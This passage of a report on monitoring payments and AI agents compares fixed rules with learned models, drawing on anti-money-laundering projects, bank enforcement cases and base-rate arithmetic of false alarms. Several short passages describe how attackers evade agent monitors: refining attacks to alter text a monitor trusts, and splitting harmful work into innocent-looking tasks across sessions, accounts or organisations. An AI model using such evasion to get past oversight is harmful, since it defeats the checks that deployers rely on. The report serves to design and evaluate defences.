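Suppose a monitor gives each payment a trust score from 0 to 100 and allows those that score at least 50. Getting a payment through is worth £1,000 to the sender, and each extra point costs £100. A sender whose true score is above 40 can then profitably buy the missing points. If the monitor raises the pass mark to 60, it again keeps out senders whose true score is below 50, but an honest sender with a true score of 55 now has to spend £500 to pass. If a point costs only £10, any sender who starts above zero can profitably buy enough points to reach even a pass mark of 100, so no pass mark separates honest senders from criminals.

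It is very easy to gain a point by rewording an email but hard to gain one by finding a more convincing destination account. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) builds these differences into the classifier by estimating how hard it is for people to change each behaviour. In a large field experiment in Kenya, the resulting decision rules outperformed those from standard methods.

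Keeping the classifier secret helps less than it might seem. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies a setting where people estimate a secret rule from data, such as other people's features. Criminals can similarly make many attempts and learn from the successful ones.

Stricter monitors also burden honest people, as in the example with the higher pass mark. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) cites research showing that this burden can be unfair, because some people are better able than others to change their features. It also describes a more hopeful possibility, that trying to score better can lead to real improvement, as when a student who studies for a better mark learns more. A monitor can use this by giving a better score to payments whose account details somebody has confirmed by telephone. If the monitor requires proof of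 the call, the easiest honest way to pass is to make the payment safer.

Attackers can adapt to agent monitors too. When testers refined their attacks against RATION, the success rate on the telecom tasks rose from 6.4% with fixed attacks to as much as 15.7%. The successful attacks changed text that RATION assumes nobody can alter, and protecting that text brought the rate down to 1.2%. Yu and colleagues did not test their 42 features against attackers who knew them.

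### Drift

A monitor's past cases become a worse guide to new ones over time, a problem known as drift. Tax and colleagues distinguish adversarial drift, in which fraudsters adapt, from natural drift, in which honest customers change their habits. The effect can be large and sudden. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, tested eBay's existing fraud score at a setting that caught 80% of fraud by value. Its precision, also measured by value, fell from 61% in April 2026 to 19% in May. They attribute such swings to changes in the mix of fraud.

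Retraining can come too late because reports of fraud arrive slowly. In the Coinbase data, most of the frauds in the eighth week belonged to one coordinated burst of small payments. Tan and colleagues assumed that outcomes became known after two weeks, so no model could be trained on the burst while it was happening. Periodic retraining raised a conventional model's recall on the burst by only 9.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which compared each payment with the customer's recent history, had a recall 38.4 points higher than the model that was never retrained. It had not seen this pattern before, but it could detect that the payments did not fit the customers' earlier behaviour.

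With agents, switching to a new model is another source of natural drift. The new model may take twice as many steps to do the same job, or half as many, which makes budgets based on the old model too tight or too loose. In their main tests, Du and colleagues set the budgets using earlier runs of the same agent they monitored. Deployers therefore have another reason to record which model is acting, so that they can compare its actions with the right history.

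### Blocked actions have no outcome

A monitor also affects the evidence later used to improve it. If a bank lets a fraudulent payment through, the victim will probably complain, but nobody finds out whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. Qu and colleagues had 2.06 million approved eBay transactions from February 2026 with known outcomes, and 3.91 million blocked ones with unknown outcomes. A model trained only on the approved transactions learns from a safer and narrower group than the one it will have to judge.

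Missed harm is easier to see than a mistaken block. Tan and colleagues point out that missed fraud eventually shows up among the payments a system allowed, while blocking a legitimate payment hides the evidence of the mistake. A team that corrects only the errors it can see will therefore have many reasons to make a monitor stricter and few to relax it.

Qu and colleagues tried to learn from the blocked transactions by having a newer risk model estimate how dangerous they were. At 80% recall, their system's precision by value was 55.2%, compared with 50.4% for a similar system trained only on approved transactions. The advantage was less consistent at 90% recall, where the system trained only on approved transactions did better in three of the four test months. The newer model's estimates are still guesses, since no one knows what the blocked transactions would have led to.

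Letting some suspicious payments through at random would give a direct answer. Tax and colleagues discuss such control groups, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) makes a related recommendation that insurers should sometimes investigate claims other than the most suspicious ones. Insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can be misled about what fraud looks like. But control groups are expensive. If a company releases 100 blocked payments of £4,800 each and 30 turn out to be fraudulent, it learns that roughly 30% of its blocks are correct, but loses up to £144,000.

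No one should let an agent delete a company's only backup just to test whether the monitor was right to flag the action. Holding an action is usually better than refusing it, because someone can then ask the principal or call the supplier. The answer determines whether the action should go ahead and provides a labelled example for the monitor. People can also review a random sample of the actions that the monitor blocks automatically, though a reviewer's opinion is weaker evidence than a real outcome.

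### Several accounts, several organisations

Running totals and first-time flags work only if the monitor can link related actions. Suppose ten independent actions each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Together they multiply the odds of harm by about 58, which raises the probability from 0.01% to about 0.6%. If the actions come from ten accounts and nobody links them, each raises the probability only to about 0.015%, which gives no reason to review any of them.

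This has already happened with AI agents. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers divided their work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic uncovered it by combining evidence from separate sessions. In the paper's own tests, a monitor that judged one session at a time caught attacks spread over several accounts only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

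Brown and colleagues' defence gives each session a suspicion score and groups sessions with similar content across accounts. When a group has built up enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious sessions together. In a simulation with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this defence caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%. The defence added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. They report that its advantage shrinks when the volume of harmless traffic is very large, and they do not consider the problem solved.

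Information about the source can help link accounts. A signed identity or a verified customer record can show that several accounts belong to one operator, and a shared fingerprint can at least suggest it. These links can be misleading, since everyone in an office may share a network address. Comparing customers' conversations also intrudes on their privacy, unlike counting one customer's payments.

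Techniques of this kind don't help much when the actions pass through different organisations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) considers harmful jobs split among different tools and outside agents, so that none receives enough context to recognise the whole. Banks have the same problem with structuring, because the legal definition covers deposits at several banks but each bank has records only of its own. An organisation that handles payments between many banks can look for patterns across all of them, an approach that the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England tested in Project Hertha. AI agents use email services, shops, cloud computers and banks, and no single organisation has a record of everything they do across these services. The deployer has the most complete record, since every tool call passes through its harness, but that record covers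 only its own agents.

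## Fixed rules and learned models in payments and anti-money-laundering systems

Any monitor that counts restarts or adds up payments needs numbers, such as how many restarts are too many and how much a new payee should raise a score. Banks use both written rules, in which people choose these numbers, and learned models, which derive them from past cases. In the most direct comparison, which used artificial data, learned models caught more than twice as many money launderers as written rules. But learned models usually need many confirmed cases to learn from, and few companies that run AI agents have them.

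### Writing a rule

A rule often begins with a single fraud. An investigator works out how it differed from ordinary payments and writes a condition that a computer can check, such as "hold any payment above £5,000 to an account the company has not paid before". The bank runs the condition over past payments to see how many frauds it would have caught and how many honest payments it would have held. If it would have held too many honest payments, the bank raises the limit and tests it again. In anti-money-laundering work, banks call these conditions scenarios, and they can buy a standard set from a software company.

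A rule is easy to read and takes effect as soon as the bank switches it on. Staff can tell exactly why it held a payment. Its main weakness is its fixed limit. If the bank holds payments over £5,000, a £4,800 invoice passes, and a criminal who works out the limit can stay below it for years. Rules also accumulate, and eventually nobody may know what would happen if the bank removed one.

### Learning the weights from past cases

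To build a learned model, a bank collects past payments, labels each one fraudulent or harmless, and computes the same features for all of them. Software then looks for the weights that best separate the two groups. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, gives each warning sign a multiplier:

odds of fraud = starting odds × the multipliers of all the warning signs present

The earlier invoice example used almost the same calculation, but someone had to estimate each ratio separately. Here the software starts with rough multipliers, estimates the chance of fraud for every past payment, and compares the estimates with what happened. It adjusts all the multipliers together so that known frauds score higher and harmless payments score lower, and stops when further changes no longer improve the estimates. Because it adjusts them together, it can allow for overlap. If new accounts and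 emailed bank details usually occur together, it won't count both in full.

The bank then tests the model on payments made after the training period and chooses the score above which it will hold a payment. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 20,000, and the software has fitted multipliers of 20 for a new account, 3 for an unusual amount, 3 for bank details from an untrusted email and 2 for urgent wording. These numbers are invented. The table compares this model with the £5,000 rule.

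| Payment | Rule | Model's estimate of fraud |
|---|---|---:|
| £4,800 to an existing supplier at a new account, with all four warning signs | Allows it | 1.8% |
| £5,200 to a new supplier that staff have approved, with only the new account as a sign | Holds it | 0.1% |
| £1,500 to an existing supplier at the usual account | Allows it | 0.005% |

The rule lets the most suspicious payment through and holds one that is probably honest, while the model ranks them correctly. But an investigator who had seen this fraud before could write a better rule that holds any payment to a new account for an existing supplier. That rule would catch the £4,800 payment and release the £5,200 one without any training data. A learned model is more useful when nobody has noticed the pattern, or when the pattern consists of many weak signs that a person would struggle to weigh by hand.

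More elaborate methods can learn combinations that nobody has specified. If the past cases include enough examples, XGBoost, the decision-tree method described earlier, could learn that an existing supplier with a new account is suspicious. A graph neural network treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them, and scores each account partly by the accounts and payments around it. This helps detect money laundering, where criminals pass funds through many accounts, but it makes scores harder to explain.

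### How banks use both

A bank can usually use both rules and models, starting with the rules the law requires. It must stop a payment to a person under sanctions even if a model gives the payment a low risk score, and an American bank must report cash deposits totaling more than $10,000 in a day no matter how respectable the customer is. These rules do not estimate anything, so they need no learned weights.

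The bank then applies its own rules for patterns investigators already know. A learned model scores everything else, and investigators start with the highest scores. Their conclusions become labels for the next round of training. Some designs for monitoring agents divide the work similarly. Surapani and colleagues keep absolute prohibitions outside their risk score, and Yang's AgentTrust applies written rules before it calls an AI model.

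### A direct comparison of rules and models

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, compared fixed rules with learned models in *Project Aurora* (2023). Researchers planted money-laundering schemes in artificial data on payments between people, businesses and financial institutions. They then used one rule-based monitor and four learned models to look for the launderers in data from one institution, from a whole country, and from across borders.

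With one institution's data, the rules caught at most 25% of the launderers, and the learned models caught more than twice as many. Most of the models trained on labelled cases also produced about 40% fewer false positives than the rules. With national data the reduction was about 75%, but that figure compares models that had national data with rules that had only one institution's, so part of the improvement comes from the additional data, which helped the rules too. A graph neural network with cross-border data caught the most launderers, about 80%.

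The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The researchers designed the laundering schemes and chose the models' features from research on financial crime and advice from compliance experts. One feature measured how close transactions came to reporting thresholds, a direct sign of structuring. If the same ideas about laundering shaped both the schemes and the features, detection was easier than it would be at a bank. Yu and colleagues' agent detector had the same problem, since its features closely matched the templates for its attacks.

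BIS also assumed that laundering patterns stay the same over time. This favours any method that learns from the past, because real launderers change their habits when banks start to catch them. The researchers did not tune the models to the data either. They assumed that equal time and effort went into setting up each one, whereas a careful bank may have spent years adjusting its rules.

Lucinity, which took part in the project, also has a commercial interest because it sells AI software for fighting money laundering. In *Charting a New Course Against FinCrime*, it describes building the artificial data. Its interest doesn't invalidate the comparison, but a bank should run the same test on its own payments before expecting to double its detection rate.

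### What Project Hertha adds

In a later experiment, BIS and the Bank of England tested how much a payment system's view across banks could help find criminals. *Project Hertha*, published by BIS in June 2025, used artificial data on 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions over one year. The data imitated personal accounts in Britain, spread across eight invented banks, and included 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. About 1% of the accounts were illicit.

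The researchers trained their models on seven types of scheme in the first nine months, then tested them on the last three months. They withheld the other three types from training to test how well the models detected unfamiliar schemes. Each monitor flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, and the table shows what share of the illicit accounts each one found.

| Schemes | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores | Increase over banks alone |
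|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Types used in training | 52% | 48% | 57% | 9% |
| Types withheld from training | 33% | 31% | 41% | 26% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% | 12% |

The increases are relative, and BIS's figures can't be reproduced exactly from the rounded shares. Overall, banks found about five more of every hundred illicit accounts with the payment system's help, which was most valuable for complicated schemes involving many accounts at several banks.

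In Hertha, the banks, the payment system and the two together all used XGBoost, so the gain came from the added network data. Results like these are sometimes cited as evidence that AI beats rules, which Hertha did not test. On a smaller scale, the project did compare a fixed and a learned way for banks to combine their own score with the payment system's. The best fixed formula took the higher of the two scores. The learned method gave the payment system's score to the bank's model as another feature and let the model learn when to rely on it. The learned method performed significantly better, and it produced the improvements in the table.

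Hertha also offers some evidence on whether a monitor needs to know who is acting. The payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the sender and recipient. Without names, it found 39% of the illicit accounts, compared with 44% for banks that had all their customers' details. This suggests that payment patterns alone provide much of the useful evidence. But the system still used a limited form of identity, because the coded identifiers let it connect one account's payments over time. The banks' advantage could also have come from their data on cash and other payment methods.

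### Learning without confirmed cases

BIS also tried methods that learn without labels. The best of them, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random points. An account that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual, so the method treats it as suspicious. Using the payment system's data, models trained on labelled cases found 39% of illicit accounts, while the isolation forest found 6%. On the withheld schemes, the labelled models still found more, 31% compared with 5%.

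Without labels, a monitor cannot learn which unusual activity indicates laundering. Many unusual accounts are innocent, such as that of somebody who has just sold a house, and many launderers try to look ordinary.

The three schemes left out of the labels were not very new, which makes it less surprising that labels from the other seven types helped so much with them. One moved money in the same network pattern as a scheme in the training data, and nearly all the warning signs that BIS lists for the three also appear among those for the other seven. These include large cash deposits, rapid movement of funds and dealings with risky countries. The result shows that a model can recognise familiar signs in new combinations. A laundering method that used none of those signs might go completely undetected.

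A more advanced model, which uses the same basic architecture as modern language models, did better on the withheld schemes. With the payment system's data, it raised average precision on them from 0.10 to 0.23. Average precision summarizes the share of flags that are correct across every possible threshold, and 1 is perfect. But for banks working alone on schemes they had trained on, the model did slightly worse than XGBoost.

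### Where the labels come from

In an artificial data set, the researchers know every launderer because they created them all. A real bank knows only about the launderers it caught, usually with its old rules, and this can badly mislead a new model.

Suppose a bank has 100 laundering accounts. Forty deposit cash in round sums, which the rules detect, and sixty move money through online shops, which the rules miss. The bank's records list those sixty as harmless, so a model trained on the records learns to treat moving money through online shops as safe. Now suppose a rival model flags exactly the 100 laundering accounts. Measured against the same records, sixty of its flags look like mistakes and its precision appears to be 40%, so the bank might reject a perfect model because its flags differed from those of the old rules.

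If a bank's new model reproduces 95% of past reports, this shows only that the model can imitate the old system, perhaps at lower cost. To find out whether the model also detects laundering that the rules missed, investigators have to examine accounts that the rules never flagged, including some chosen at random.

BIS also suggests that banks record different outcomes separately, for example by distinguishing accounts that an investigator cleared from those that nobody examined, instead of labelling both "harmless". It cites research by Jullum and colleagues (2020) showing that this improves detection. It also recommends that banks tell the payment system what happened to each account the system flagged, so that the model can learn from its mistakes.

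Neither kind of evidence is enough alone. Real records include real criminals but don't identify many of them. Artificial data, as in Aurora and Hertha, are perfectly labelled but contain only the crimes their designers imagined. A convincing case for learned models would need a trial at a working bank in which rules and a model monitored the same payments, and investigators reviewed a sample of the payments flagged by each without knowing which had flagged them.

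### TD Bank

Somebody has to keep rules up to date, an important practical problem that experiments like Aurora don't measure. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, installed its monitoring system in 2008. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank used some of the software company's standard scenarios without considering whether they suited its products and risks.

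TD Bank's system could not monitor 98% of domestic payments through ACH, the network that carries American wages and bill payments, because it lacked the codes to recognise them. Employees noticed in 2012 and proposed a monitoring scenario for these payments, but a senior manager rejected it. Later reviews wrongly reported that the system covered ACH, and nobody tested whether it did. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* reports that 92% of total transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

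TD Bank hardly changed its monitoring scenarios as its risks changed. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that the bank added no new scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022. FinCEN's order mentions a dozen new ones between 2013 and 2015, so the two accounts differ slightly on when the changes stopped. The bank paused all scenario changes during a software upgrade that began in 2016, and again while it was replacing the system. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. The bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion.

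This case is weak evidence against fixed rules, because a learned model would not have caught a payment that never reached it. FinCEN blames underinvestment. The bank had too few staff and long backlogs of alerts, and managers listed keeping costs flat among their accomplishments. Such a bank would probably have neglected a learned model too. Still, rules become outdated when nobody revises them, and regular retraining would at least have forced the bank to look at recent data.

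Companies that run agents can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a company checks every payment its purchasing agent makes through the payment tool, then gives the agent a web browser. The agent can now pay through the bank's website, where transactions aren't checked against the payment rules. Before improving its score on the payments it already monitors, the company should list every way the agent can move money and test whether the monitor detects each one.

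### The bunq case

Bunq, a Dutch online bank, went to court over how much freedom it had to use data analysis. It assigned each new customer a profile of a regular user, which it derived from customer data with the help of AI. One such profile described someone aged 18 to 60 who makes up to 150 payments a month and keeps no more than €10,000 in the account. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), argued that a profile was no substitute for establishing why a particular customer wanted an account. In 2019, DNB ordered bunq to change its methods.

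In October 2022, the highest Dutch court for such cases held that the law requires a bank to determine the purpose of a customer relationship but does not prescribe how, according to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*. Bunq could therefore use its profiles for this and monitor transactions on that basis. Vixio's *'A Historic Day'* adds that DNB had failed to show why bunq needed to ask existing business customers more questions.

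Allen & Overy's account of the bunq ruling supports a narrow reading, that a bank may choose its method if the method meets the legal duty. The court did not find that AI monitoring works better than rules, or even that bunq's worked well. Some reports made the ruling sound broader. Pinsent Masons' *Ruling on use of AI in banking security*, for example, says the court found that DNB was wrong to ban bunq from using AI to screen clients.

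Bunq also lost on several points. According to DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), the court agreed that bunq had broken the rules on investigating where customers' money came from, identifying the real owners of client companies, and dealing with politically exposed persons, such as senior officials. A statistical profile can't replace these checks, because the law requires banks to establish specific facts about individual customers.

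In May 2025, DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for failures between January 2021 and May 2022. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) describes four files on high-risk customers in which bunq had not followed up its own alerts properly. Bunq also could not explain why it had reported some transactions to the authorities but not others with similar characteristics. It appealed in November 2025. The fine shows that a bank free to choose its method must still explain the decisions that follow. It isn't evidence that the scoring was poor, because it concerns what happened after the alerts.

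Rules are easier to explain than learned models, though not always by much. A single rule gives a clear reason for an alert, but several hundred overlapping rules may be almost as opaque as a learned model. Investigators can also be shown which features raised a model's score the most, and BIS recommends giving them such reasons. Knowing that a new account and an unusual amount raised the score tells an investigator what to check, even if they can't follow every calculation.

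### What supervisors accept

In a rule proposed in April, the US regulator FinCEN (2026) urges financial institutions to consider whether machine learning or generative AI could help them fight financial crime, but it requires no particular technology. It also promises that banks that experiment responsibly will face no additional risk of enforcement solely because they used something new. A bank could presumably still face enforcement if its experiment left payments unmonitored.

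The proposal encourages banks to use AI. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), when deciding whether to act against a bank, the agency's director would consider whether it uses tools such as AI that show its programme is effective. In general, a bank with a properly designed programme would face enforcement only for significant or systemic failures to carry it out. FinCEN warns against programmes that satisfy the requirements only on paper. If a bank's testing shows that a new activity is high-risk and the bank keeps treating it as low-risk, the programme is not reasonably designed.

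In the same month, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced their guidance on the risks of using models. Under the Federal Reserve's nonbinding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies expect a bank to check that a model's design makes sense, compare its output with real outcomes and keep monitoring its performance. The guidance excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving, though the agencies still expect banks to find suitable controls for them.

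This could encourage banks to use fixed rules, because a bank that writes a simple limit of £5,000 may have less to document than one that learns a better limit from data, even if nobody has tested the simple limit. The effect may be small, since Orman, writing for the trade publication Bank Director, expects most anti-money-laundering systems still to count as models. FinCEN also shares the industry's concern that guidance on model risk may be too burdensome and poorly suited to financial crime. Comparing a model's results with real outcomes is especially difficult, because banks seldom find out whether a suspected launderer was guilty.

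Banks are waiting for more detail on generative AI and agents. The consultancy CRA (2026) reports that the American agencies plan to ask for information about both.

European rules leave banks considerable choice. The EU regulation on payment authentication, which Britain has kept, lists factors that monitoring must consider but does not specify whether people or software should set the weights. In the Netherlands, DNB seems to have become more open to learned models before it lost part of the bunq case. Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam's bunq wins AML appeal against DNB* reports bunq's statement that DNB had published a study a month earlier favouring techniques such as machine learning.

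Supervisors treat the choice between rules and models as open. They have little reason to settle it, because they can require a bank to show that its monitoring covers the right transactions and that someone acts on the results. A bank can meet both requirements with either method, though TD Bank used rules and met neither requirement.

### Starting with few harmful cases

Hertha's data contained roughly 18,000 illicit accounts, all correctly labelled. A company that runs a purchasing agent might have 20 confirmed harmful actions after a year, or none. Twenty cases are too few to fit reliable weights for dozens of features. If eight of them fell on a Tuesday, a model could easily treat Tuesday as a sign of fraud.

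Twenty known cases are too few to test a monitor properly. If a monitor catches 16 of the 20, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so the company can't tell whether the monitor is excellent or mediocre. This applies to written rules as much as to learned models, although people can at least read the rules and look for obvious gaps.

So most companies should begin with rules. They can write a rule after one incident, or before any incident if the danger is obvious. For example, a company doesn't need 18,000 cases to decide that an agent should not pay an existing supplier at a new account until somebody has phoned the supplier. The drawback is narrow coverage. The keyword rule that Yu and colleagues tested raised no false alarms but missed three quarters of the turns labelled as attacks.

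The company can meanwhile collect cases for a learned model. BIS lists several ways for a payment system to obtain its first labels, and they suit agents to different degrees:

- It can start with a method that looks for anomalies and add labels over time. This looks unpromising for agents, because they do unfamiliar but harmless things all day, especially after someone gives them a new tool.
- It can create artificial cases. A company can attack its own agent in a test environment and record what happens, which gives correct labels but only for attacks that the testers thought of.
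- It can obtain past cases from other organisations. Companies that use the same agent software could pool their incidents through the firm that sells it, provided that they remove confidential data first.

Companies can also collect labels by asking the employee or supplier about each action the monitor holds, as described earlier, but a bank can't rely on a suspected launderer's answers.

General-purpose language models can get around the shortage because they can judge an action without fitted weights, as one did with the burst of fraud in the Coinbase data. They can also apply block rules written in ordinary language. They still need testing on real cases, and their mistakes are harder to predict than those of a £5,000 limit.

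When the company has enough cases to train a model, it can run the model alongside the rules for a few months. The model scores every action but blocks nothing, and reviewers examine a sample of the actions on which the model and the rules disagree. If the model catches harm that the rules missed and doesn't raise many more false alarms, the company can use its scores to decide which actions need approval. The outright prohibitions should stay in place whatever the model's score.

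Companies will probably need to revise learned weights for agents more often than banks revise theirs, because a company may change its agent's tools or underlying model several times a year. A rule against paying unconfirmed accounts remains valid after such a change, but a learned score for unusual behaviour may not, so the company should retest the score on the updated agent's actions before relying on it.

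## False positives, review capacity and cost

Somebody has to review each action that a monitor holds, and most of those actions turn out to be harmless. Before choosing a monitor, a company therefore needs to know how many actions to expect it to hold, how long people will take to check them, and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The monitor has a false positive rate of 0.4% and a recall of 83%, the rates Anthropic reports for its pre-action check in Claude Code.

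| | Actions per day | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 100 | 83 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 4,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 4,083 |

Precision is 2%, so reviewers dismiss about 48 alerts for every harmful action they find. At five minutes per alert, review takes 340 hours a day, or full-time work for more than 40 people. Finding each harmful action takes about four hours of review, and the monitor misses another 17 harmful actions a day.

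Even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions would have a precision of only 2.4%. For half of the alerts to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall roughly fifty-fold, to about 0.008%, or one harmless action in 12,000.

Computer security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Axelsson published *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined an office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. The false alarm rate affects the share far more. If the records are grouped into 100,000 events and the detector wrongly flags one event in a thousand, it raises 100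 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its alarms are real, the same share as in the example above.

Axelsson's title refers to people's habit of ignoring the base rate when they judge such a test. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions would probably not increase at the same rate. Agents fit that prediction, since a company can double the number of actions its agents take just by running more of them.

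### Precision measured on a test set full of attacks

Yu and colleagues report a precision of 0.90 for their fraud-style detector, but half of the interactions in their test set were attacks, so that figure is not directly comparable with the 2%.

The results don't include the false positive rate, but it can be calculated from the precision and recall if harmful and harmless cases were equally common. With 1,000 of each, a recall of 0.66 means 660 correct flags. At a precision of 0.90, those 660 are 90% of all flags, so about 73 harmless cases are flagged, a false positive rate of about 7.3%.

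At that rate, a million actions a day would produce about 73,000 false alerts and 66 true ones. Precision would fall from 90% to 0.09%, and reviewing the alerts would take more than 6,000 hours of staff time a day.

The assumption of equal numbers may well be wrong. Yu and colleagues scored about 6,000 partial interaction histories but do not state how many came from attacks. Their four attack patterns last two, four, four and three turns. If the patterns were equally common, about 3,900 of the histories would come from attacks, and the false positive rate would be nearly 14%. If only a third came from attacks, the rate would be about 3.7%. Precision on the million actions stays below 0.2% under all three assumptions.

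The calculation shows only that precision on a balanced test is not a reliable guide to precision in ordinary work. It doesn't predict how the detector would perform at a company, because an operator could raise the score at which it flags an action, trading some recall for fewer false alarms.

A perfect score on a test can mislead in the same way. The simple keyword rule in that experiment had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.25. If it raised no false alarms on 3,000 harmless cases, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%, by the statistical rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of cases. On a million actions a day, that would mean up to 1,000 false alerts alongside 25 true ones. Ruling this out requires a much larger sample of harmless actions, which is easy to collect.

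### When an intervention is worth its cost

A precision of 2% may still be perfectly acceptable if checking is cheap and the harm is expensive. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, C_FP the cost of stopping a harmless action, and C_FN the loss from missing a harmful one. Intervening is a mistake when the action is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

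p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and then dividing by C_FP + C_FN gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose phoning the supplier about the £4,800 invoice costs £5 in staff time. The call is worth making when the chance of fraud exceeds 5 / 4,805, or about 0.1%. Suppose also that blocking a genuine payment costs £50, because staff have to sort out the late payment and apologise to the supplier. Blocking is then better than paying when the chance of fraud exceeds 50 / 4,850, or about 1%.

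The earlier estimates for this payment ranged from about 1% to 11%, depending on how much the warning signs overlapped. All are far above 0.1%, so the company should make the call without first settling which estimate is right. A badly calibrated score matters much less for cheap interventions than for expensive ones.

The 1% threshold applies when the company can only block a payment or do nothing, but it can also phone to check a payment. Suppose that a call costs £5 whether or not the payment is genuine, and that it detects nine out of ten frauds. The table gives the expected cost of each response at four of the scores calculated earlier.

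| Chance of fraud | Pay | Telephone first | Block |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01%, no warning signs | £0.48 | £5.05 | £50.00 |
| 0.6%, what the bank can see | £28.80 | £7.88 | £49.70 |
| 3.5%, allowing for overlap | £168.00 | £21.80 | £48.25 |
| 11%, ignoring overlap | £528.00 | £57.80 | £44.50 |

On these figures, paying is cheapest below about 0.12%, telephoning between 0.12% and 8.5%, and blocking above that. Having a good check raises the threshold for blocking from 1% to 8.5%, so the company annoys far fewer suppliers.

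By the same formula, some actions need no score. If an agent wants to delete a company's only backup, and losing it would cost £100,000, a £5 check is worthwhile if the chance that the deletion is a mistake is above 0.005%. The base rate in this section, 0.01%, is higher than that, so the company should require a check every time. For a test file worth £1, the check is worthwhile only if the deletion is more than 83% likely to be a mistake. A monitor that applies one threshold to both will check too many test files or too few backups.

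### Log, ask, delay or block

A monitor can match its response to the risk. Logging an action uses almost no resources and helps later investigations, but it doesn't prevent harm. Asking the principal takes a little of their attention. Delaying the action slows the task but allows time to gather more evidence. Blocking it can prevent the whole task from being completed.

In Yu and colleagues' detector, when a score is too low for blocking, the system can still switch off the agent's most powerful tools, ask for confirmation or send the case for stricter review. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running agents that can pause a session and alert the user, who can continue if the alarm was false.

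The burden of a false alarm also depends on who deals with it. In Claude Code, the agent usually responds to a block by finding another way to do the job, which is much less of a burden than taking five minutes of a person's time. The 340 hours in the example would be necessary only if people reviewed every alert.

Waiting can be a useful response to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. In the example at the start of this section, one flag raises the chance of harm from 0.01% to 2%. A second flag of the same strength would raise it to about 81%, or to much less if the same harmless habit set off both.

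Waiting for review is a bad idea when the harm happens at once. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged internal process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If reviewers are overloaded, this rule stops harmless work, but letting flagged processes run until someone confirmed the alarm would allow harmful work to continue. OpenAI's choice makes sense where a pause would do much less harm than the process might.

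Asking people unnecessary questions makes them less attentive to later ones. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, paper mills and ships which suggest that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. He also repeats an old burglars' saying that the best time to attack a building with an alarm is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. He knew of no experiments on this effect in computer security.

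Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one of the permission requests each tester saw with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells an automated alternative. But the drop over a session fits what Axelsson found in other industries, and Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission requests.

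If the person approving the £4,800 payment would notice only 13.6% of frauds, a £5 question is worth asking only when the chance of fraud is above about 0.8%, rather than the 0.1% that would apply if they noticed every fraud. A company that sends its staff fewer and better questions can therefore prevent more harm than one that asks about everything. Phoning the supplier is also a much better check than clicking "approve", because the caller learns something new.

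### Are 90% of money-laundering alerts false?

Software companies and consultants often claim that more than 90% of banks' money-laundering alerts are false, and many give no source. The best-known public figures come from the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, which surveyed 19 institutions in 2018. In 2017 those institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. About 96% of the alerts therefore led to no report, which is roughly where the popular claim comes from.

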